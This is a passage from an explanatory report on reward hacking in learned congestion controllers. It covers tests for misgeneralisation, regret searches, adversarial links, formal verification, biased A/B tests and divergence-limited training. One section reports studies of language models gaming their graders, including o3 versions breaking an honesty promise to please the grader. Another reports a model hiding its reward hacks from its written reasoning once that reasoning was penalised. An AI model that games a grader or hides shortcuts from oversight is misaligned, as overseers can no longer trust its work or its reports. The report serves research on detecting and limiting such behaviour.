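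They could also change how the link responds. For example, a simulated radio link might go to sleep when packets are sparse, so that sending faster lowers the delay. A controller with the habit of slowing down when delay rises would increase the delay further with every step. A controller that searched, and could work out the link's behaviour from its recent history, might speed up instead. Only speeding up would be informative, because a controller that searched with a fixed model of ordinary links would also slow down.

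To test for misgeneralisation, a team could train 20 copies of the controller on links without random loss and 20 on links with it, then run them all on the link with 1% random loss. If the first group settled near 138 packets per second and the second near 300, the likely cause of the lower rate would be the lack of random loss in training. If both groups contained a mixture of the two rates, chance differences between training runs would matter more.

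Formal checking can also describe what a small neural network does, and a designer can act on the result without deciding whether the network has a goal. A verification program can cover every input in a range, not only the inputs someone has tested. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a check of this kind on a version of Aurora with one layer of 48 units. The check searches for poor network conditions, with high delay and loss, in which the controller fails to lower its sending rate.

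### Language models that reason about the grader

The debate matters more for language models because they have already learned about training from text. They can reason about the grader, the program that scores their answers, and act on their predictions of what it rewards. A model that does this behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

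Højmark and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. They put this information in documents instead of the prompt because a model that reads it in a prompt may suspect a test. If each copy then behaves as its grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

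They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that had no safety training. The test was a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

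The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Another experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to reward hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the hacking version.

This is good evidence against extending Turner's argument to every language model. It doesn't show that these models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to achieve something else. The effect is also not universal. In December 2026, the blogger vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

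Most arguments about which traits training favours remain qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### When a faulty reward changes other behaviour

A faulty reward can also affect behaviour on tasks it never scored. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that training a model on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate targets. Once it has learned to pursue approval at the expense of the task, it can do so wherever the two conflict.

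The Anthropic study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt openly permits or requests the shortcut, so a model that takes it is following instructions. The reward still favours the shortcut, but the prompt is meant to limit what else the model learns from being rewarded for it. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

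Penalising the bad behaviour can have unintended effects too. Google studied a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training pressure had acted on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

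If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

In the Google result, training again failed to distinguish between two behaviours. A model penalised for what it writes about shortcuts can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking them or by not mentioning them.

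### How much of this applies to a small network

The case for caution with Aurora rests mainly on the nine failed copies, which show that a tiny controller can score well in training and badly elsewhere. The language-model results add less because a network with 48 units, or even a few hundred, that receives only delay and loss statistics has no information about a grader. It can't form beliefs about what the grader rewards, and it doesn't write out its reasoning, so there is no admission to remove.

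The controller also has only one task, so misbehaviour can't spread from coding to conversation as it might in a language model. But it can still spread from one link to another, because the network uses the same weights on every link. If a sender learned to transmit in bursts because this made Cubic back off, it might also do so beside a video call that doesn't back off. This is a prediction, and it depends on whether the sender's statistics look similar in the two situations.

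The admission controller described earlier is a closer counterpart to Google's finding. It can lower its recorded loss by refusing packets before they reach the counter. It can learn this without understanding the penalty, because it only has to try it during training and be rewarded.

The language-model evidence would apply much more directly if a team used a language model as the controller, as some researchers have begun to do. Such a controller could already have learned assumptions about graders and tests before it sent any packets.

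## Testing the trained controller in simulation and on live traffic

The same reward can produce both good and bad controllers, so a designer has to test the trained policy as well as the reward formula. The test that takes the least work runs during training. The training program computes and records the reward along with some measures that the reward leaves out, but never uses these extra measures to update the policy.

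In the two-sender example, the most useful held-out measure is A's throughput. A graph of the training run would show B's reward rising while A's throughput fell. Pan and colleagues found the drops described earlier by tracking the true reward in the same way. A single check is not enough, because in one of their Riverraid tests the true reward rose before it fell, and an early check would have missed the fall.

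A held-out measure becomes less trustworthy once a team uses it to choose between policies. If the team trains 100 controllers and keeps the one that leaves A the most throughput, that controller may have scored highest partly because of errors in the measure. The team can reduce this problem by choosing the controller on one set of simulated links and reporting its result on another.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

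Sometimes nobody can measure the real objective, even in a test. For these cases, Pan and colleagues propose a task called Polynomaly. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable but not optimal. The detector must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

Their detectors work like this:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for road traffic or 32 times for COVID.
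2. At regular steps, compute how likely each policy would be to take each action in the situation that the unknown policy has reached.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the policies would act identically.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one score, using either their mean or their range.

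The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Simulator and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
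| Highway merge, average speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

No detector did well in every case. The two based on means were barely better than guessing on the average-speed proxy, under which cars learned to stop on the ramp. The detector based on the range did much better on the COVID policies, possibly because these differed from the trusted policy at only a few moments, and averaging would dilute those differences.

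The numbers are also less impressive than they look. The first row compares 7 problematic policies with 3 acceptable ones, which gives only 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost 5 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which is high when a detector catches most problematic policies and raises few false alarms. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first row, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

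A more basic limitation is that distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm. If Cubic were the trusted policy, a sender that rightly ignored random loss could score as high as one that crowded out other senders. A high score is therefore a good reason for a person to inspect the run, but a poor reason to reject the policy automatically. Pan and colleagues add that if designers use a detector in training, the policy will be optimised against it, so the detector would have to remain reliable under that optimisation.

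### Searching for conditions where a controller fails

These tests only cover the conditions that somebody chose to simulate. Hè and colleagues built a system, REGUARD, that searches for conditions in which a controller does much worse than it could. It measures this by regret:

regret(*e*) = *J*(best known policy, *e*) − *J*(controller, *e*)

Here *e* is a scenario, a sequence of link conditions, and *J* is the total reward a policy earns in it. For Sage, a learned congestion controller, the best known policy is whichever of Cubic, BBR and NewReno (an older loss-based rule) earns the most in that scenario. The comparison matters because every controller scores badly on a link that almost stops working. Regret stays small in that case and is large only if a known algorithm did well where the controller didn't.

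A second reinforcement learning program searches by changing the link's capacity step by step, and in some versions its loss and delay too. Its reward is higher when regret is higher. Sage and the hand-written rules each run on their own copy of the link, with the same changes at the same moments.

These searches found the shortfalls of 43% to 64% mentioned earlier. In one scenario, Sage delivered 94% less throughput than BBR. Park, a controller that assigns jobs to ten servers, performed poorly when most jobs were small. It sent 76% of them to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

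REGUARD then turns the failures into rules. It compares what Sage and the better policy did in each risky situation and labels Sage's action as too aggressive, too cautious or fine. From these labels, another program derives short rules based on thresholds, such as unusually high loss combined with unusually long delay. When a rule matches during use, REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's action by a small fixed step, and otherwise it leaves the action unchanged.

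Hè and colleagues report that the rules shrink the gaps by 79% to 85%, although their detailed figures for Park work out at 73%. They also compared the rules with further training. The table gives Sage's remaining gap on a normalised scale, where lower is better:

| Version of Sage | Normal conditions | Worst conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.009 | 0.288 |
| With runtime rules | 0.006 | 0.058 |
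| Trained further on one kind of bad scenario | 0.078 | 0.201 |
| Trained further on every kind | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| Trained further on scenarios of rising difficulty | 0.148 | 0.155 |

Further training helped in the worst conditions but made Sage much worse in normal ones, because it changed the weights that Sage uses everywhere.

The regret that a search finds is a lower limit on the worst case, because some policy outside the reference set might have done better and the search may have missed a worse scenario. Hè and colleagues prove that the result is close to the worst case if both errors are small, but a designer cannot directly measure either.

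### Why a bad reward can pass the search

Regret compares two reward totals calculated with the same formula. For Sage, the formula is 0.60 times the share of capacity used, plus 0.25 times the ratio of the shortest round-trip time to the current one, minus 0.15 times the normalised loss. A large regret therefore shows that the controller is bad at maximising its reward, but it can't show whether the formula rewards the wrong behaviour.

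If the reward is only the negative of packet loss, a sender that sends nothing earns 0 in every scenario, while Cubic, BBR and NewReno earn 0 or less. The idle sender's regret is therefore never above zero, so the search would not flag it, even though it delivers no data. If the idle sender were one of the reference policies, any useful sender that lost packets would show regret, and the rules would require it to back off.

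The tests also could not show whether Sage harms other traffic, because each controller ran alone on an emulated link. Adding a competitor would not be enough, because the score would still count only Sage's own packets.

The designer can keep the same search but change its score. For the two-sender link, the program could vary the buffer, the capacity and when A starts and stops. It would score each setting by how much less throughput A gets when sharing the link with the learned sender instead of a second Cubic sender. This search could detect a learned sender that causes bursts of loss to make Cubic back off, even though the sender's reward doesn't measure that behavior. It would still miss any harm the designer hadn't thought to score.

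### An adversary that controls the link

Chen and colleagues partly took this approach with CCLab, whose adversaries change a link's capacity while a controller runs. The final version scores every controller on link use and queueing delay, whatever reward it was trained on.

This result required the redesign described earlier, because under the adversary's first reward, the controller could simply have been trading link use for shorter queues. The new reward increases as link use falls, but subtracts a penalty whenever both the latest delay and the average of the last few readings are below the controller's normal delay. Chen and colleagues prioritised link use partly because designers optimise most TCP controllers for large transfers. For video calls, a designer might well prioritise low delay instead.

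When the adversary could set any capacity from 1 to 96 megabits per second, it kept jumping between the two extremes, which makes any controller look bad. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second and compared the adversary's sequences with random ones under the same cap.

| Controller | Use of the link, random changes | Use of the link, worst sequence found | Controller that the worst sequence was designed for |
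|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 96% | 83% | Illinois |
| Canopy (learned) | 90% | 83% | Canopy |
| Cubic | 95% | 76% | Vegas |
| Vegas | 65% | 48% | Vegas |
| Illinois | 99% | 80% | Vegas |
| LP | 86% | 56% | Canopy |

Four of the six controllers did worst on a sequence that the adversary had designed for a different controller. Cubic, for example, used 87% of the link on the sequence designed for it but only 76% on the one designed for Vegas, and its delay was still above normal. The adversary trained against Cubic had missed a much worse sequence, so these figures too are only lower limits on how badly a controller can do.

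LP's large drop partly reflects its purpose, which is to carry background traffic and give way at the first sign of congestion. On the sequence designed against it, delay built up over several swings in capacity until LP cut its rate sharply, even though capacity had started to return. Orca used 93% of the link on the same sequence, which is better for a large download but not necessarily for a background transfer.

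Chen and colleagues also trained Orca further, drawing one in five training sequences from the adversary. On the sequence designed to defeat Orca, its use of the link rose from 85% to 92%, and its delay fell slightly. Its use of ordinary links hardly changed, but on one set of them its queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. This side effect was milder than the one Sage showed after further training, perhaps because most of Orca's training was still on ordinary sequences.

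### What formal verification can prove

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none, but formal verification can do so for a precisely stated property. The verification program treats the neural network as a set of equations and either proves that no input in a given range breaks the property or returns an input that does.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz) uses Aurora to explain two kinds of property. Safety means something bad never happens, such as Aurora slowing down when there is no loss and almost no queue. Liveness means something good eventually happens, such as Aurora speeding up if those conditions continue. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a liveness failure from earlier tests, in which Aurora sometimes lowered its rate to the minimum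 and stayed there despite excellent conditions.

Liveness is hard to prove because a run can last for any number of steps. Checking every run of up to five steps may reveal a failure, but it can't rule out one that takes six. A method called k-induction solves this by searching for five consecutive steps, from any starting point, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never speeds up. If no such stretch exists, Aurora must speed up at least once in any five consecutive steps of excellent conditions, however long the run. If the search finds one, that stretch may start from a situation that can never occur, so the next search has to look for a longer stretch.

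Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, checked a retrained version of Aurora that sees three intervals of history, or nine inputs. They tested three properties:

- If a larger share of packets arrives, Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If the delay ratio falls, it should not make that switch either.
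- If all the inputs change slightly, it should not reverse direction.

In each case, the inputs could change by at most 0.01. Across 70% of each input's range, three verification programs proved all three properties. Across the full range, one program found violations of all three, and the other two ran out of time.

The proof covers less than the 70% figure suggests. It applies to about 4% of all combinations of inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), though many of the others may never occur on a real link. The violations may also be less serious than they sound. With Aurora's original step size, the smallest change that counts as a violation is a switch from raising the rate by 0.6% to lowering it by 0.6%. A change this small does no damage in a single interval and matters only if it keeps happening.

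Verification can also be part of training. *Canopy* (2024) describes a method that produces a controller together with a certificate, a proof that the controller has the properties its designers asked for. Hè and colleagues, however, call formal verification impractical for Sage. A guarantee about Sage's throughput would need equations for the link, the queue, the losses, the background traffic and the neural network. These views are compatible, because it is much easier to prove how a small neural network responds to its inputs than how well it will perform.

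Experts usually supply the properties, but Chaudhary and colleagues generate them from older algorithms. If none of the trusted algorithms would take a certain action in some range of conditions, the learned controller shouldn't either. The researchers intend this as guidance, since a learned controller may do better by departing from the old rules.

None of the properties proved for Aurora covers harm to other senders. Aurora's inputs contain no information about A's throughput, so a verification program would also need a model of A and the shared buffer.

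### Why ordinary live tests mislead

A simulated link contains only the competitors and users that its designer included, so a controller eventually has to be tested on real traffic. The usual method is an A/B test, in which a company runs the new controller on a random few per cent of its traffic and compares the results with the rest. This works if the two groups don't affect each other, but on a congested link they do, because their packets wait in the same queue.

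Suppose A and B each send 150 packets per second over the link that carries 300, and everything arrives. In a test, B then switches to a new controller that sends 250. B now delivers 187.5 packets per second and A delivers 112.5, so the new controller appears to deliver 67% more than the old one. If the company switches A as well, 500 packets per second reach the link. Each sender delivers 150, as before, but now loses 40% of its packets.

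In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues define the quantities that an ordinary test mixes up. Let *T*(*p*) be the average result for traffic with the new controller when it runs on a share *p* of the traffic, and let *C*(*p*) be the average for traffic that still has the old one:

- The A/B difference is *T*(*p*) − *C*(*p*), which is +75 packets per second in the example.
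- The total effect is *T*(1) − *C*(0), the change when everyone switches. Here it is 0.
- The spillover is *C*(*p*) − *C*(0), the change for those who keep the old controller. Here it is −37.5.

An A/B test measures only the first. It predicts the total effect if neither group's results depend on how many others have switched.

Spang and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, where ten senders shared a link of 10 gigabits per second:

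| Change | Result of any A/B test | Result when everyone changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two connections per application instead of one | Twice the throughput, no more resent data | Same throughput, three times the share of data resent |
| Spacing packets out evenly | Half the throughput, no less resent data | Same throughput, much less resent data |
| BBR instead of Cubic | Much higher throughput if only a few senders switch | Same throughput |

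The first result occurs because the old loss-based rule in this test gives each connection an equal share of the link. If one of the ten applications opens a second connection, it has two of the eleven connections and gets two elevenths of the capacity. If all ten do so, there are twenty connections, and each application is back to a tenth.

The BBR result means that a team that tried either BBR or Cubic on one connection in ten, with the other algorithm on the rest, would see a huge improvement from the one it tried. A designer can run every mixture in the laboratory, but nobody wants to give an untested controller all the traffic on the Internet.

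### Two Netflix links

Spang and colleagues had a rare chance to measure the total effect on real traffic at Netflix. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company limited the data rate of its videos, which cut its traffic in many countries by 25% and reduced congestion. But in an ordinary A/B test that its engineers ran later, the limit appeared to make congestion slightly worse.

Netflix had two 100-gigabit-per-second links to the same Internet provider. Both were congested every evening, and they carried similar traffic. In a comparison week with over five million viewing sessions, most measures did not differ significantly between the links. In the five-day experiment, which covered about 14 million sessions, Netflix limited 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other.

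This design includes an ordinary A/B test on each link. Comparing the limited sessions on the first link with the unlimited sessions on the second also gives a close estimate of the total effect, and comparing the unlimited sessions on the two links gives the spillover.

| Measure | A/B tests | Total effect | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower in both | 12% higher | 16% higher |
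| Shortest round-trip time in a session | 5% and 12% longer | 24% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Wait before a video starts | No significant fall | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |

Both A/B tests got the direction of the effect wrong for throughput and round-trip time. On the mostly limited link, congestion started later each evening and ended earlier, which helped everyone using it. The unlimited sessions gained slightly more than the limited ones, so comparing the two groups on that link alone would make the limit look harmful.

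Netflix had to resend fewer bytes, but its total traffic fell by a larger percentage, so the share of data resent rose by 10%, as it might if congestion had worsened. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 gigabytes are resent at first, the share is 1%. If the limit cuts the total to 750 gigabytes and the resent data to 8.25, the share rises to 1.1% although 17.5% less data is resent. In the real data, the share fell by 20% in the busy hours and rose by 16% in the others, while the number of resent bytes fell in both. A controller rewarded for a low share of lost packets could be penalised for an improvement like this.

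The experiment was limited to two links, the only suitable ones Netflix found among thousands. Even before the experiment, the links differed in one respect, with sessions on the first 20% more likely to freeze while waiting for data. The experiment also tested a data limit rather than a learned controller, but the errors in the A/B tests came from sharing a queue, which learned senders also do. Similar problems occur outside networks. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) cites tests of recommendation algorithms that could show an effect in the wrong direction because both groups supplied training data to the same system.

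The total effect covers only the traffic of the company that runs the test. If Netflix switched all its traffic to a sender that took capacity from other companies, the total effect could look excellent. The spillover is a better warning of harm to other companies' traffic. The company can measure the harm to its own Cubic flows, and another company's Cubic flows on the same link would be harmed roughly as much.

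### Gradual rollouts and switchbacks

Companies rarely have a pair of matching links. An easier way to look for interference is to use the gradual rollout that most already do for safety. Engineers record both groups' results at each stage as the new controller's share of traffic rises from 1% to 5%, 50% and finally 100%. If the groups don't affect each other, the difference between them stays the same and the old controller's results don't change. Comparing results at the end of the rollout with those at the beginning gives the total effect.

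Other things change during a rollout, so the effect of a change made on a Friday, for instance, gets mixed up with the effect of the weekend. Rollouts also favour the old system. A team that spaced packets out evenly, as in the laboratory test, would see throughput fall by half in the first small group and would probably stop long before the benefit appeared.

A switchback test switches nearly all of a network's traffic between the old controller and the new one at random times. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) explains that this suits congested systems because the extra congestion one user causes soon disappears and everyone has the same version at any moment. Spang and colleagues suggest periods of about a day and recommend leaving 1% to 10% of the traffic on the other version, so that the test also measures spillover.

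Switchbacks take a long time to run because sessions in the same period affect each other, so each period counts as roughly one observation, however many people it includes. Effects can also carry over from one period to the next, for example when a long video starts under the old controller and continues after the switch. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer observations.

Spang and colleagues tested both designs on the Netflix data as if only one link existed at a time. The switchback results matched those from the paired links on every measure, within the switchback's margin of error. The rollout results were reasonably close on most measures but biased on throughput and the share of resent data, probably because of the weekend. This is encouraging but not a full test, because Netflix didn't switch a link back and forth, so any carry-over between periods could not have shown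 up.

### The Puffer trial

Even without interference, a live test can be too small to detect a realistic improvement. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, ran a public website called Puffer that streams live television. It randomly assigns each session to a method of choosing picture quality, and viewers don't know which method they have. In about a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison lasted about eight months and covered 637,189 streams:

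| Method | How it works | Time frozen | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using learned predictions | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using recent throughput | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | Follows a simple rule based on how much video is stored ahead | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |

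Pensieve did well in simulation, but here it did not beat the simple rule overall. Its picture quality was clearly lower, and the small difference in freezing was within the margin of error. A flawed proxy probably explains part of this result. Pensieve's reward counts the video's data rate, while the other methods are designed for picture quality. A higher data rate doesn't always improve the picture proportionally. RobustMPC-HM had the least freezing but the worst picture of the five, so a designer who looked only at freezing would have picked it.

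Fugu uses machine learning in a more limited way. A neural network predicts how long the next few seconds of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses these predictions to choose. Yan and colleagues trained the network on data from Puffer, and its predictions can be checked against the actual arrival times a few seconds later. Viewers with Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average. The whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand it.

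The margins of error were wide because only 4% of streams froze. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per method, the time frozen was uncertain by 13% to 21% either way. With one year per method, a 20% improvement would have been undetectable. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing it to 5% would take roughly 7 to 18 times as much video. Three earlier papers had claimed gains of 10% to 15%, 3% to 14% and 12% to 25%, based on recordings of throughput or on live experiments lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues also cite a Facebook test of a controller like Pensieve, which found no clear change in freezing even with 30 million streams.

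The Teams trial described earlier, a later live test, did find a small improvement: users marked slightly fewer calls as poor.

Interference probably had little effect on the Puffer trial. Puffer served about 60 streams at a time across the Internet, so two of its viewers would seldom have shared a congested link. This also means the trial could hardly have detected a method that improved its own viewers' video by slowing down other users of the same link.

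## Limiting and repairing a faulty proxy

When a controller scores well on its proxy reward but does its job badly, the designer can always write a new reward and retrain, but the new reward may also be faulty. Other remedies depend on what information is available. If the designer trusts only the existing behaviour, they can keep the new controller close to it. If people can judge some runs, the designer can use their judgements to correct the reward. If someone can measure the real goal now and then, the designer can stop training before performance on it gets worse.

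### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlated with the goal under the base policy, so it should be safest among policies that behave much like that one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalize this idea in *Correlated Proxies* with two definitions and a guarantee.

"Correlated Proxies" defines a reward as an *r*-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, with *r* above zero, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it. This standard is easier for a proxy to meet than Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order.

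For the guarantee, measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, taken across what the base policy visits. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*))

where *D* is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

*D* = Σ μ(*s*, *a*)² / μ₀(*s*, *a*) − 1

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps discounted, and μ₀ is the same for the base policy. *D* is 0 if the shares are identical and infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does.

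The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − *r*². A policy at divergence *D* can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − *r*²)*D*), so any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, which requires a divergence of at least 1. At a divergence of exactly 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At 2, the guaranteed rise is 0.19, and above about 2.8, no rise is guaranteed. At 4, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.25.

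The limit can make even the reward for low packet loss usable. Suppose existing senders on the toy link that carries 100 packets per second spend equal time at loads of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and Aurora's formula is the true reward. Across those loads, minus loss has a correlation of 0.99 with the formula. A sender that always uses 0.9 has a divergence of 3, a guaranteed gain of 1.06 standard deviations and an actual gain of 1.12. An idle sender has an infinite divergence because no existing sender is idle. The limit therefore excludes the idle sender, which training on minus loss would otherwise favour, and training favours a load of 0.9 instead.

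The limit also makes the new controller inherit the base policy's faults. If existing senders used only loads of 1.1 and 1.2, the new one could do no better than a load of 1.1, where it would lose 14% of its packets. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some systems a better policy exists but no policy has a guarantee above zero.

### Why limiting the actions is not enough

Developers of language models already use a limit of this kind when they penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's responses and the base model's. This divergence compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up when a controller acts repeatedly.

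Suppose the base policy's action *a* in Aurora's update rule has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new policy's has a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation. The two are hard to tell apart in any one interval, because their divergence is only 0.02. But the new policy raises its sending rate by about 0.25% per interval, so after 400 intervals the rate is about 2.7 times its starting value. The base policy would almost never reach that rate by then.

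Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in a simulator of insulin treatment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and it never returns. Doubling that probability hardly changes the policy's actions, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time it spends in the good state falls from a half to a third.

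They therefore limit how often the policy visits each state, as well as which actions it takes there. For a language model that answers one prompt, the two limits are the same, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This may be why a limit on actions works well for chatbots, and it is a reason to doubt that the same limit would work well for agents that take many steps.

Penalizing chi-squared divergence discourages rare, extreme behaviour much more than penalizing Kullback–Leibler divergence does. If a policy visits some state 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the Kullback–Leibler penalty for that state grows with the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7, while the chi-squared penalty grows with 1,000 itself.

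### What the limit gained in tests

In a large system nobody can compute these shares of time directly. Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, ORPO, estimates them:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy.
2. Train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a state and action came from. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀.
3. Subtract a penalty from each proxy reward. The penalty grows with μ/μ₀ and with a strength λ, which the theory sets at √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.
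4. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards, then repeat.

They tested it in five environments. Three are versions of Pan and colleagues' simulators, though in the insulin simulator the proxy now favours low cost and the true reward is the patient's health. In a fourth, a small language model acts as the proxy for a larger one. The last is a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. The table gives the median true reward of five training runs, with the best divergence and strength for each kind of limit:

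| Environment | Proxy, no limit | Base policy | Limit on actions | Limit on states | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 | Same as actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

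In the traffic and insulin tasks, the limit on states gave about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward gave. In the COVID task it gave only 21%. The language model's gain was also small, and a separate language-model judge chose the trained model's answers over the base policy's only 53% of the time. The tomato result makes the method look better than it should, because the researchers made that base policy by adding random moves to one that had already learned from the true reward.

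In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the average-speed proxy and the true reward under trained policies. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy was therefore reasonable for human drivers but stopped being reasonable when the trained cars learned to block the ramp.

The main weakness of these results is that the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the limit, which a designer usually can't do. The next table shows how much the strength matters for the chi-squared limit on states and actions, with the strength as a multiple of the proxy reward's standard deviation:

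| Strength | Road traffic (base policy −2.28) | Insulin (base policy −72.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −54.4 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −50.9 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −113.3 |

The traffic policy still hacks the reward if the limit is too weak. If the limit is too strong, the policy should at worst match the base policy, since copying the base policy incurs no penalty. But the insulin policy did much worse than the base policy at a strength of 1, so the training or the discriminator's estimates had probably gone wrong. A designer who sets the strength from the theory still needs to test the result. With *r* = 0.8, the formula gives a strength of 0.6, which is between the last two rows.

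### Planning for the worst true reward

Knowing *r* narrows down what the true reward could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. They train the controller to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards is worst for it. Each round goes as follows:

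1. Run the current policy and estimate its proxy gain *P* and its divergence *D* from the base policy, using a discriminator with far more training than ORPO's.
2. Work out the worst true reward for this policy. A formula gives it directly, so there is no need to train an opponent.
3. Update the policy to score better on that reward.

The true gain in the worst case, again in standard deviations, is

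*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *P*²)

For a proxy gain of 1 and *r* = 0.8, the two formulas compare like this:

| Divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Algebra shows that both formulas reach zero at the same divergence for any *r* and any positive proxy gain. The exact formula therefore doesn't certify any improvement that the simpler one doesn't. Using it gives a better estimate of the size of the improvement and changes which policy training favors.

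Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments. Their true rewards for traffic are on a different scale from those in the earlier table. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0:

| Environment | Base policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | New method, true reward | ORPO, worst case | New method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
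| Road traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
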